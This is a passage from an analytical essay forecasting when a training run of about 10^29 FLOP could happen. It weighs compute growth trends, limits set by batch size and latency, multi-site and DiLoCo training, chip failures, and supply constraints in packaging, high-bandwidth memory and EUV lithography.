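The ten results range from 0.8 to 4.1×10^27 FLOP, and five of them lie between 1 and 2×10^27. The starting run, at 1.3×10^27, is toward the lower end. The calculation also treats the whole period as pretraining. Chip utilization is usually lower in reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts one token at a time.

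The length of the run is the least certain input. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reported 90 to 120 days without giving a source. Its cost estimate for the run is those lengths multiplied by 100,000 chips and an hourly rental price, so the lengths may well have been assumed for that calculation.

*GPT 6* (Thompson, 2026), a commentator's running record of the model, estimates that Astra's training started around January 2026 and that pretraining ended around July. Six months of continuous training on 100,000 chips would give 3.1×10^27 FLOP. The January date is a guess. On March 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was training a model at the Texas site that he hoped would be the world's best, and Thompson takes this to mean Astra. But OpenAI finished training GPT-5.5 that month, and Altman may have meant that model. If GPT-5.5 occupied the site until March, Astra's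 main run had about four months before OpenAI described results from an internal version on August 1.

OpenAI has not said how long the training run took. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports dozens of benchmark scores but no training compute, and Brockman declined to discuss the model's internal details. The public evidence supports no estimate more precise than three to six months.

Huang also wrote that 400,000 GPUs were "coming online next". If OpenAI used them all for one run of 90 to 120 days, and they were no faster than Astra's GPUs, the run would reach about 6 to 8×10^27 FLOP. The target run is 16 to 21 times larger.

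### Fourfold or fivefold growth

From GPT-3 to the starting run, training compute rose about 4,100-fold in roughly six years, or 4x a year. If the 2026 figure is wrong by a factor of three, the rate is between 3.3x and 4.7x. Epoch AI's fitted trend is 5x a year, with a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x. Growth of 5x a year from GPT-3 would have produced a run of nearly 6×10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, more than four times the starting run.

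Much of the difference probably comes from starting at GPT-3, which had ten times as many parameters as any earlier dense language model. A line drawn from it therefore starts unusually high. Epoch AI instead fits a line through the models that ranked among the five largest, and finds that this line has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. If the line passed through a third of GPT-3's compute in mid-2020, growth from there to the starting run would be 4.7x a year.

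Other samples give similar rates. Epoch AI found that training compute for notable models of all kinds grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024, with an interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. For models released after February 2022, it found growth of 4.4x a year, but with a much wider interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Two years of data can barely distinguish fast growth from slow growth, so a slowdown that began in 2024 or 2025 could easily go unnoticed. The intervals also cover only the scatter of the data points. If outsiders have misjudged the compute of recent models in the same direction, for instance by assuming 8-bit training too early, the fitted rate has an additional error that the intervals don't include.

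Epoch AI also separated growth since 2018 into its three main parts.

| Part | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40 percent |
| Length of run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33 percent |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27 percent |

The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, less than the 4.17x that Epoch AI measured for training compute over the same period, because many models have a compute estimate but no recorded chip count or training length. Among models with all three, the product grew 4.27x a year. All these rates are below the 5x trend, which covers only language models since 2020. Changing the number of models in the sample, or moving its start by a year, made little difference to the growth in compute. But limiting the sample to the five largest models raised the share of growth that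 came from using more chips to 48 percent.

### The pause in 2025

Growth was uneven within this period. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the stages that follow it. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimated, from limited data, that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance or using more compute for post-training.

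OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but experiments on large models take more time and compute, post-training needs tasks and data that the company did not yet have, and Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. The run would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which it also needed for customers and experiments.

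This way of saving compute could not last long. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1 percent of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. After that, tripling post-training would take almost as much compute as tripling pretraining too. The article therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and the estimates for Astra are consistent with that. You had expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. If the figures for Mythos and Astra are right, one came about a year sooner, unless reinforcement learning made up a large part of the total.

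The pause's effect on a trend line depends on which models are included. Epoch AI found that most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5x a year would have reached 56 times its compute by the end of that period. The largest models came much closer to that trend, with Grok 4 using about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4. A line through the largest models therefore kept rising in 2025, largely because of xAI, while a line through the best models would have been nearly flat until 2026.

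A forecast of the target run must first establish what developers can build, and the largest models are a better guide to that than the best models, which are better evidence of what developers choose to build. In 2025, better methods gave most developers a cheaper option than a larger run. Another such advance could delay the target run even if the chips and power for it existed.

A model's training compute also became harder to define. GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, because OpenAI's total research compute was growing. A developer may also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and there is no settled rule for whether the larger model's compute counts toward the smaller model's total.

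### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

Run length accounts for a third of past growth, and it is the part most likely to stop growing. Suppose a developer wants to finish a model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the run more time but commits it to older chips and methods. Let L be the length of the run in years and g the continuous rate at which chips and methods together improve. The useful compute by the deadline is then proportional to:

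L × e^(−gL)

The first factor is the time spent training, and the second is the penalty for starting L years before the deadline. Lengthening the run raises the first factor at a proportional rate of 1/L and lowers the second at a rate of g. The gain exceeds the loss until L reaches 1/g, so a run of that length gives the best result.

Epoch AI estimates that training methods improve 3x a year and that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35x a year. As continuous rates, these add up to ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year. The best length for a training run is then 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months, which rounds to the nine-month limit given earlier.

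This nine-month limit comes mostly from improvements in methods. If only chips improved, the same formula would give an optimum of 40 months, so a developer who could switch to new methods partway through a run would have much less reason to stop at nine. If spending rose 3.5x a year on top of the improvements in chips and methods, and a run could use only the chips bought at its start, the best length would fall to about four and a half months. Epoch AI leaves spending growth out of its main estimate because it believes developers can add newly bought chips during a run.

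Useful compute also changes fairly little when a run is somewhat shorter or longer than the optimum. On Epoch AI's central figures, six-month and twelve-month runs each achieve 94 percent of the maximum useful compute, while a three-month run achieves 67 percent. Extending a run from three months to 8.6 would therefore raise its useful compute only 1.5-fold, although the raw number of operations would rise about 2.5-fold. A company facing competitors may prefer to stop at six months, since it would have most of the benefit by then.

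Run length grew 1.4x a year across 38 models, and Epoch AI calculates that this trend reaches the optimal length in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The trend implies a typical run of a little over six months in mid-2026, about twice the length assumed in the estimate for Mythos. Either the 2026 runs were shorter than the trend, or they lasted longer than assumed and used up to twice as much compute as the outside figures suggest.

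If runs stop getting longer and the other trends continue, growth in training compute falls from 5x to about 3.6x a year. A hundredfold increase would then take 3.6 years instead of 2.9, which puts the target run in early 2030. Epoch AI notes that developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by spreading a run across several sites. Even if the target run lasted nine months, it would need about 2.7 million chips of the kind that trained Astra, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization.

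## Theoretical limits: signal delay, data movement and training across several sites

The target run would need millions of chips working on the same model at once, which training allows only up to a point. Text has to pass through a model's layers, its successive blocks of calculation, one after another, and the updates after each batch also have to happen in sequence. Every run therefore has a minimum length, however many chips a developer buys. Published estimates imply that the minimum for the target run is well below 90 days. They also suggest that many chips would be left waiting for data in a 90-day run of this size, unless developers use larger batches or faster connections.

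### Dividing one model among many chips

Most of the arithmetic in a layer is multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four ways to divide this work. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch, and the groups combine their corrections once per batch. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass their results along. Tensor parallelism divides individual multiplications among several chips, which must exchange results after every one or two. Expert parallelism, which works only for sparse models, places the parts of a layer that handle different tokens on different chips.

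Developers combine these methods. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, for example, Falcon-180B's developers divided the batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and each multiplication 8 ways to use 4,096 GPUs. In any combination, the layers and the batches still have to run in order.

### Critical batch size

A developer can reduce the number of batches by making each one larger. Every batch gives the training software an estimate of how each parameter should change, and averaging over more tokens makes that estimate less noisy. Once the estimate is accurate, more tokens add little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

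progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

A batch of the critical size achieves half the maximum progress per training step. A batch ten times larger achieves 91 percent of the maximum, which is 1.8 times the progress for ten times the compute.

The critical batch size rises as models improve, because the remaining errors are subtler and take more text to measure. Researchers disagree about how quickly it rises. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows as the sixth root of training compute. They also cite Bi and colleagues, the developers of the DeepSeek models, who found growth close to the cube root, although many of their models were trained on more text than the compute-optimal amount. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found that the critical size increases when data and model size grow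 together, and their formula makes it proportional to tokens^0.47.

The target run needs ten times as many tokens as the starting run, so the number of updates rises unless batch size also grows tenfold. In all three estimates, the maximum growth in batch size is less than tenfold.

| Growth of critical batch size | Larger batches at 100x compute | More updates in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Compute^(1/6) (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph) | 2.2x | 4.6x |
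| Tokens^0.47 (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.0x | 3.4x |
| Compute^0.33 (Bi and colleagues) | 4.6x | 2.2x |

Larger models usually have more layers too. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that, among the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained, the number of layers grew roughly as parameters^0.27, so a model with ten times the parameters would have about 1.9 times as many layers. If the target run took as long as the starting run, each layer would have to finish its work on a batch in a quarter to a ninth of the time.

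Zhang and colleagues' formula also gives the absolute size of the critical batch. Epoch AI quotes the formula with a constant of 17.75, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses 22.91. For the dense version of the target run, with 660 trillion tokens, these constants give critical batches of about 160 million and 210 million tokens, respectively. Both estimates are long extrapolations, since the 2025 paper applied the formula to runs of at most 152 billion tokens.

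### The minimum length of a run

Three quantities determine how long a run must last even with unlimited chips:

minimum time = (tokens / batch size) × layers × delay per layer

Epoch AI estimated the delay per layer by adding up its steps. Each step is a matrix multiplication followed by combining the results across GPUs. The multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds on an A100, however small the matrices are, and combining the results within an eight-GPU server takes about 9.2 microseconds more. A standard layer needs four of these steps on the way forward through the model and four on the way back. Eight steps of 13.7 microseconds add up to about 110 microseconds per layer.

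Very large models need tensor parallelism across many servers, and signals take longer to travel between servers than within one. In Epoch AI's example, 16 servers exchange results at each step, so a step takes about 50 microseconds and a layer takes about 400 microseconds.

Epoch AI used a batch size of 60 million tokens, which people outside OpenAI speculate GPT-4's training reached. With a delay of 120 microseconds per layer, the largest model that a developer could train in nine months would have about 700 trillion parameters and, by the formula for depth, roughly 900 layers. Training it on 14 quadrillion tokens would take about 230 million batches, each lasting at least a tenth of a second, and would use 6×10^31 FLOP. With the longer delay between servers, the largest run falls to 7×10^30 FLOP. Allowing batches to grow as the cube root of model size, an assumption Epoch AI calls speculative,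 gives the range quoted earlier, 3×10^30 to 10^32 FLOP.

The same arithmetic gives a minimum length for the target run. The dense version would have about 390 layers and 11 million batches, and would take at least 5.5 days with a delay of 110 microseconds per layer, or 20 days with 400. The sparse version would take at least 10 to 38 days or so, if its depth scales with its active parameters. Both minimums are under 90 days, but they depend heavily on batch size. If batches could hold only 4 million tokens, slightly more than GPT-3's, the dense version would take at least 82 days with the shorter delay and about ten months with the longer one.

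Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the hard limit for a three-month run at about 2×10^31 FLOP, 150 times the target run. Their calculation uses batches of 4 million tokens, but assumes only 100 layers and a shorter delay per layer. Its agreement with Epoch AI's range is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because Epoch AI followed their method and Erdil worked there. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimates are very sensitive to the inputs, and put the error in a related estimate at a factor of ten or a hundred. If their limit were a hundred times too high, the correct limit would still be about 1.5 times the target run.

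The sensitivity comes from a square in their formula:

largest run ∝ (batch size × run length / (layers × delay))^2

Doubling the length of a run allows twice as many updates and therefore twice as many tokens. A compute-optimal model can then have twice as many parameters, so total compute rises fourfold. Doubling the batch size or halving the delay has the same effect. If larger models also need more layers, compute grows with run length to the power of about 1.6 instead of 2. A run three times as long could therefore use between six and nine times as much compute.

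### Why chips would spend more time waiting

Utilization begins to fall at a much smaller scale. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on H100s in eight-GPU servers, searching for the best way to divide each model. Utilization dropped below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain at about 2×10^28 FLOP for dense models and about 7×10^28 FLOP for sparse models.

The cause is the size of the piece of work each chip receives. Multiplying two square matrices with d numbers along each side takes about 2d^3 operations, but the chip moves only about 3d^2 numbers in and out of memory. If the developer halves d to share the work among more chips, each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but still moves a quarter of the data. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can do about 300 multiply-add pairs in the time it takes to move one byte, so it needs matrices of about 900 numbers on a side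 to stay busy. Connections between servers are slower than a chip's own memory, so an eight-GPU server needs a much larger piece, about 26,000 numbers on a side at 16-bit precision.

As models grow, the compute needed for compute-optimal training rises with the square of the number of parameters, but the work in one batch rises only about in proportion to that number. Finishing in the same three months therefore requires dividing each batch among so many more chips that each chip gets a smaller piece. Faster chips can also lower the threshold. For dense models, it was 2×10^28 FLOP on the H100 and 3×10^28 FLOP on the older A100, because the H100's arithmetic had improved more than its memory and connections.

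The target run is 6.5 times the threshold for dense models and almost twice the threshold for sparse models. A developer could still complete it in three months on this equipment, but would need more chips than the simple hardware formula gives. By a rule of thumb in the same paper, utilization in this range is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the chips would make a run 1.6 or 1.7 times faster.

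The simplest remedy is a longer run. In the paper's formula, the threshold also rises with the square of run length, so a dense target run would return to good utilization if it lasted about seven and a half months, and a sparse one if it lasted about four. For the dense run, batches 2.5 times larger would have the same effect as the extra time.

The assumption about batches matters more than any other. Zhang and colleagues' growth rate raises the threshold for dense models from 2×10^28 to 3×10^30 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. With Bi and colleagues' rate, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph get 3×10^33 FLOP, which they consider rather optimistic. Because changing one poorly measured exponent can move the threshold by a factor of 100,000, the threshold is weak evidence that the target run will be inefficient.

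Better connections also help. NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, joined only the eight chips within each server in the baseline simulation. The table shows how the threshold would change if NVLink could join any number of chips, or if all delays were ten times shorter.

| Equipment | Dense models (FLOP) | Sparse models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in eight-GPU servers | 2×10^28 | 7×10^28 |
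| Delays ten times shorter | 1×10^29 | 7×10^28 |
| NVLink among all chips | 4×10^29 | 7×10^29 |
| Both changes | 5×10^31 | 1×10^32 |

Full NVLink alone would be enough for the target run. The 72-chip racks that trained GPT-6 Astra are a step toward that, but their faster chips also need more data per second to avoid idling.

### One run across distant sites

One site may not be able to supply enough electricity for the target run, so developers may want to spread the run over several. Data parallelism suits this best because sites have to exchange corrections only once per batch. Google has said it trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centers, although Epoch AI notes that the distance between them is unclear.

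Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometer loop connecting the main data-center regions of the United States. One trip around it takes 55 milliseconds, and each update needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could therefore include at most about 240 million updates. At 60 million tokens per batch, that many updates would allow a run of 6×10^31 FLOP. These delays would take up about 14 days of the dense target run, which has 11 million updates.

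Sending the corrections takes longer than the signal delay. For a model with 16 trillion parameters at 8-bit precision, each site must transmit about 256 trillion bits per update, twice the size of the model. A current high-end network switch carries 51.2 trillion bits a second, so an exchange takes about five seconds. Epoch AI calculated that this exchange time would limit a 300-day run to 3×10^28 FLOP, about a quarter of the target run.

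The dense target run has about twice as many parameters, so each exchange would take ten seconds with one switch. Over 11 million updates, the exchanges would take 3.6 years. Sixteen switches would reduce that to 82 days, still far too long for a three-month run. Epoch AI expected that developers could install 8 to 32 switches between each pair of sites and that each switch would become several times faster by 2030. The resulting bandwidth of 4 to 20 quadrillion bits a second would allow runs of 3×10^29 to 2×10^31 FLOP. At those speeds, the target run's exchanges would take 3 to 17 days. With the signal delay added, they would take a fifth to a third of a 90-day run, but about a tenth or less of a nine-month run.

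Building such connections would take money and time but no new physics. The MAREA cable across the Atlantic carries 200 trillion bits a second over 6,000 kilometers and cost $165 million. Twenty such cables would reach the lower of the two speeds for about $3.3 billion, though undersea costs may be a poor guide to costs on land.

### Synchronizing less often

Sites could also exchange corrections less often. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model, often for 30 or more updates, before communicating. The sites then calculate how much their parameters have changed from the last shared version and average those changes. The software updates the shared version using this average and part of the previous changes (momentum), and every site continues training from the result.

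If the target run exchanged data over a single switch after every update, the exchanges would take 3.6 years. Exchanging data every 30 updates would reduce this to about 44 days, and every 100 updates to 13 days. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured this drawback on models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters. They tuned the settings separately for each model up to 2.4 billion parameters, then extrapolated from those results to set the two largest. With eight copies, prediction error was 3.9 percent higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model but only 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion parameters. At 10 billion, error was lower than in ordinary training, by 0.19 percent with two copies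 and 0.29 percent with four. The shrinking penalty is encouraging for much larger runs.

DiLoCo also worked well with larger batches. According to Charles and colleagues' fitted formulas, the best batch size for a 10-billion-parameter model trained with two copies of the model is about three times that for ordinary training. If that held at larger scales, training would need fewer sequential updates, which would also ease the delay limit.

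Model quality suffers more when exchanges are very infrequent. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports a small experiment in which two machines trained a language model together. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 34.1 with an exchange at every update, 35.4 with one every 128 updates and 36.4 with one every 512. With four machines, though, the model that exchanged every 128 updates did slightly better than the one that exchanged at every update, so differences of this size may be partly noise.

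Early versions of DiLoCo still made every site wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Each group of chips trains at its own pace and sends a small part of the model at every step to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and sends back an update. In tests at Google, dense models with up to 9 billion parameters and sparse models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters performed about as well as models trained the ordinary way. The dense 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, against 67.8 with ordinary training, and 55.3 on image benchmarks, against 56.2. Using 16 groups instead of 8 lowered image scores in a smaller model.

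The same team trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as when all the chips were in one data center. Ordinary training over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Douillard and colleagues call this comparison somewhat contrived, because a developer planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

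Acker and colleagues, however, found in 2025 that their version of DiLoCo gave worse models than ordinary training, and Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that this result is contrary to theirs. The experiments are also very small by current standards. The longest run of the 5-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens, took about 3×10^22 FLOP, and the target run is four million times larger. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a similar method for models above 100 billion parameters, which is closer to the 33 trillion of the dense target run but still far below it.

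### Failures, faults and new designs

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that chips never fail. They expect failures in clusters of a million or more GPUs to be difficult but probably manageable, and Epoch AI sees no fundamental limit from failures. But in ordinary training, one failed chip can stop all the others. Douillard and colleagues simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. With 2.4 million chips, somewhat fewer than a nine-month target run would need, a chip fails about every 13 seconds.

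| Share of the cluster's time spent on useful work | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unable to continue without failed chips | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| Ordinary training, able to continue with fewer chips | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| Eight independent groups | 98% | 94% | 80% |

The simulation uses a deliberately severe failure rate, so real clusters may do better. But it shows that failures could delay a large synchronized run more than slow connections would, and that methods designed for distant sites may be useful even within a single site.

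Software faults are harder to express in a formula. A faulty chip affects only its own group, but all groups run the same code, so a programming error can damage every copy of the model. Douillard and colleagues record the order of messages and failures during a run so that engineers can repeat it exactly. This should make errors easier to find, but it doesn't recover the time lost to a failed run.

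Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simplify the model by leaving out attention and assuming that each token in a sparse model goes to a single expert. Both simplifications probably make their results too optimistic. Sending tokens to several experts, for example, adds communication. Reinforcement learning adds another sequential process, because the model generates each attempt one token at a time. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens would take about 17 minutes, no matter how many other attempts ran in parallel.

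Design changes could also raise the limits. A wider model with fewer layers would need fewer sequential steps. Epoch AI cites experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of performance, but nobody has shown that developers can leave those layers out from the start. New optimizers, the rules that turn each batch into parameter changes, might make much larger batches useful, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that the best-known candidates will ever be practical for the largest runs.

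## Production figures for chips, packaging and memory

Completing the target run in six months would take about 12 million H100-equivalents (H100e). The run requires 1.3×10^29 operations, and an H100 completes about 1.1×10^22 in six months at 8-bit precision and 35 percent utilization. The earlier figure of 21 million assumed 90 days at 40 percent utilization. Other chips count in proportion to their 8-bit speed, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips are equal to about 2.3 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

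Nvidia alone now ships that much computing power in about six months. How fast production can keep growing is harder to estimate, and it matters because a training run of this size has to compete with every other use of AI chips.

### From lithography machine to server

Production starts with lithography, in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the machine makes by hitting droplets of tin with a laser. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that a wafer made with the 3-nanometer process goes through about 70 rounds of patterning, 20 of them with EUV.

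The chipmaker then cuts the wafer into dozens of processors, called logic dies. A single die can't be much larger than 850 square millimeters, so Nvidia's Blackwell joins two of them. Separately, memory companies stack dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers, to make high-bandwidth memory. By Patel's figures, one stack moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, at least 20 times what ordinary memory could move along the same length of chip edge. Without that speed, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data.

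In advanced packaging, the manufacturer mounts the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of densely wired silicon. The dominant method is CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Server makers then install the finished chips in racks with ordinary processors, networking and cooling.

| Step | Main suppliers | What slows expansion |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Thousands of specialized suppliers; about 70 machines a year |
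| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC, about 90 percent | New factories take two to four years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | New factories take about two years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Complex equipment and trained staff, but quicker to add |

Chip factories are slow to build because they need clean rooms to keep out dust, a speck of which can ruin a chip. Their owners are also cautious about expanding. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes how price collapses reduced the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three. After the pandemic, chipmakers lost money by expanding to meet duplicate orders. TSMC and the big memory makers all spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand for AI chips took off.

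### Sales so far

Google holds about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, implying a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100e. If the world started 2026 with 20 million H100e and other designers add about 7 million, it will end the year with around 50 million. The target run would use nearly a quarter of them.

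That share falls quickly if production keeps growing. The table starts from assumed sales of 30 million H100e in 2026 and compares three growth rates after that.

| Annual growth in sales | World total, end of 2027 | World total, end of 2028 | Target run's share at end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 95 million | 160 million | 7 percent |
| 2x | 110 million | 230 million | 5 percent |
| 2.5x | 125 million | 310 million | 4 percent |

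Quarterly sales have followed the top rate in the table, 2.5x, since 2024. Epoch AI found that growth was about 6x in 2023, when Nvidia was introducing the H100. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026. Epoch AI's projection for Nvidia, nearly 100 million H100e in 2028, implies growth of about 2.1x a year.

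AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* has held up well so far. It projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100e to 100 million by the end of 2027. If the starting figure is for the end of 2024, growth at that rate gives about 22 million at the end of 2025 and 51 million at the end of 2026, close to the totals above.

Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e. That was twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, because Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more chips and shifted to faster ones. At the third-quarter rate, Broadcom would need a year and a half to ship enough TPUs for the target run. The rate will probably rise, since Broadcom has begun production shipments of a newer model, the TPU 8i, according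 to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

### Epoch AI's 2024 supply model

In August 2024, Epoch AI modeled how many chips a single training run could use by 2030. It started from an estimate that factories produce 100,000 to 330,000 advanced logic wafers a month. If production grew 5 to 20 percent a year, factories would make 10 to 37 million wafers by 2030, and about a fifth would go to data-center GPUs.

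In Epoch AI's model, packaging and memory limit how fast chip production can grow. TSMC planned to raise packaging capacity 60 percent a year through 2026, and recent expansions had ranged from 30 to 100 percent. One analyst firm expected the volume of high-bandwidth memory to grow 45 percent a year. Epoch AI therefore assumed that production of GPU dies would grow 30 to 100 percent a year. Faster chips would increase total computing power further.

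After allowing for chips that go to other developers or serve customers, the median result was 100 million H100e for one run, enough for 9×10^29 FLOP, or about seven times the target run. The range was 20 to 400 million H100e, or 10^29 to 5×10^30 FLOP. The low end falls just short of the target only because it also assumes a short run. At 40 percent utilization, 20 million H100e would perform 10^29 FLOP in about ten weeks.

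The right-hand column gives later data for checking the model's inputs. Its figures are taken or calculated from the supply estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-components dataset, using the midpoints of the packaging ranges.

| Input | Expected growth per year | Growth since |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging capacity | 30 to 100 percent | 159 percent in 2024, 87 percent in 2025, about 43 percent in 2026 |
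| High-bandwidth memory | 45 percent, by volume | 94 percent in 2025, by value |
| Advanced logic wafers | 5 to 20 percent | About 53 percent in 2025 |

Packaging has grown about sevenfold in three years, close to the top of the assumed range, although growth has slowed each year. Memory is harder to judge because its growth in value partly reflects changes in price and product mix.

The number of logic wafers grew far faster than the model allowed. Some of the growth probably came from using spare capacity. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometer lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and near or above 100 percent by the end of the year. The growth may also be overstated, because Epoch AI infers wafer counts from revenue at fixed prices, so a price rise would look like extra wafers.

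Chip sales are also consistent with the model. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the long-run improvement in performance per chip at about 1.6x a year. If that rate held, sales growth of 2.5x a year would require about 1.6x as many chips each year, which is in the middle of the assumed range for dies. So the early years look at least as good as the model's assumptions. But filling idle production lines is a one-time gain, and the shortages of 2026 began after most of this growth.

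### The shortages of 2026

For several years, AI companies could get more wafers and memory by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. On those figures, they could have taken a much larger share of logic production.

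There was less room for growth than the 12 percent figure suggests. It covers all processes from 3 to 5 nanometers, but the newest AI chips have been moving onto the 3-nanometer lines, which phone chips also use. CNAS reports that customers have booked TSMC's newer 2-nanometer capacity through 2028, along with all the capacity of a planned Arizona factory that is not yet under construction. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027.

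Memory is also in short supply. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025, according to CNAS, and flash storage prices more than 300 percent. High-bandwidth memory makes the shortage worse because each gigabyte takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Patel estimated in March that memory accounted for about 30 percent of the largest technology companies' capital expenditure in 2026, and expected prices to double again.

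Large buyers have responded by reserving supply years ahead. According to Patel, Nvidia had about $90 billion in long-term contracts in March and was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers. CNAS notes that such contracts can leave late buyers unable to get extra supply at any price. Even Nvidia is reducing the memory specifications of its 2027 flagship chip because of cost and limited supply, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei.

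Memory makers built few new factories while they were losing money in 2023, and Patel expects no significant new ones until late 2027 or 2028. Micron bought an existing factory from a Taiwanese maker of older chips to get capacity sooner. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

In the meantime, AI's extra memory has to come largely from consumer devices, and estimates of how much can be diverted vary widely. Analysts cited by CNAS expect the smartphone market to shrink by 13 percent in 2026. Patel's firm projected a fall from 1.1 billion phones to 800 million, or 27 percent. The two sources also disagree on whether AI or consumer devices use more memory now. CNAS attributes more than half of DRAM demand to AI, using a chart adapted from SemiAnalysis, while Patel said consumer devices still used more than half of all memory.

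Packaging was the main constraint in 2023 but is now less limiting. SemiAnalysis calls it "tight but easing", although analysts blamed it when they cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million.

### Patel's case for lithography as the next limit

Patel expects the constraint to move again by 2028 or 2029, to ASML's lithography machines. He estimates that filling a gigawatt of data-center capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips would take about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometers, 6,000 at 5 nanometers and 170,000 of DRAM. Each 3-nanometer wafer needs 20 EUV passes, which adds up to 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.

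A machine processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = about 590,000 passes a year

Making a gigawatt of chips in a year therefore takes about 3.5 machines. These machines cost roughly $1.2 billion in total, while the data center that uses the chips costs about $50 billion.

Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines. Patel expects ASML to deliver about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, bringing the total to around 700. If all of them were used for AI, they could make enough chips each year for 200 gigawatts of data centers. OpenAI's Sam Altman has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would require about a quarter of that capacity.

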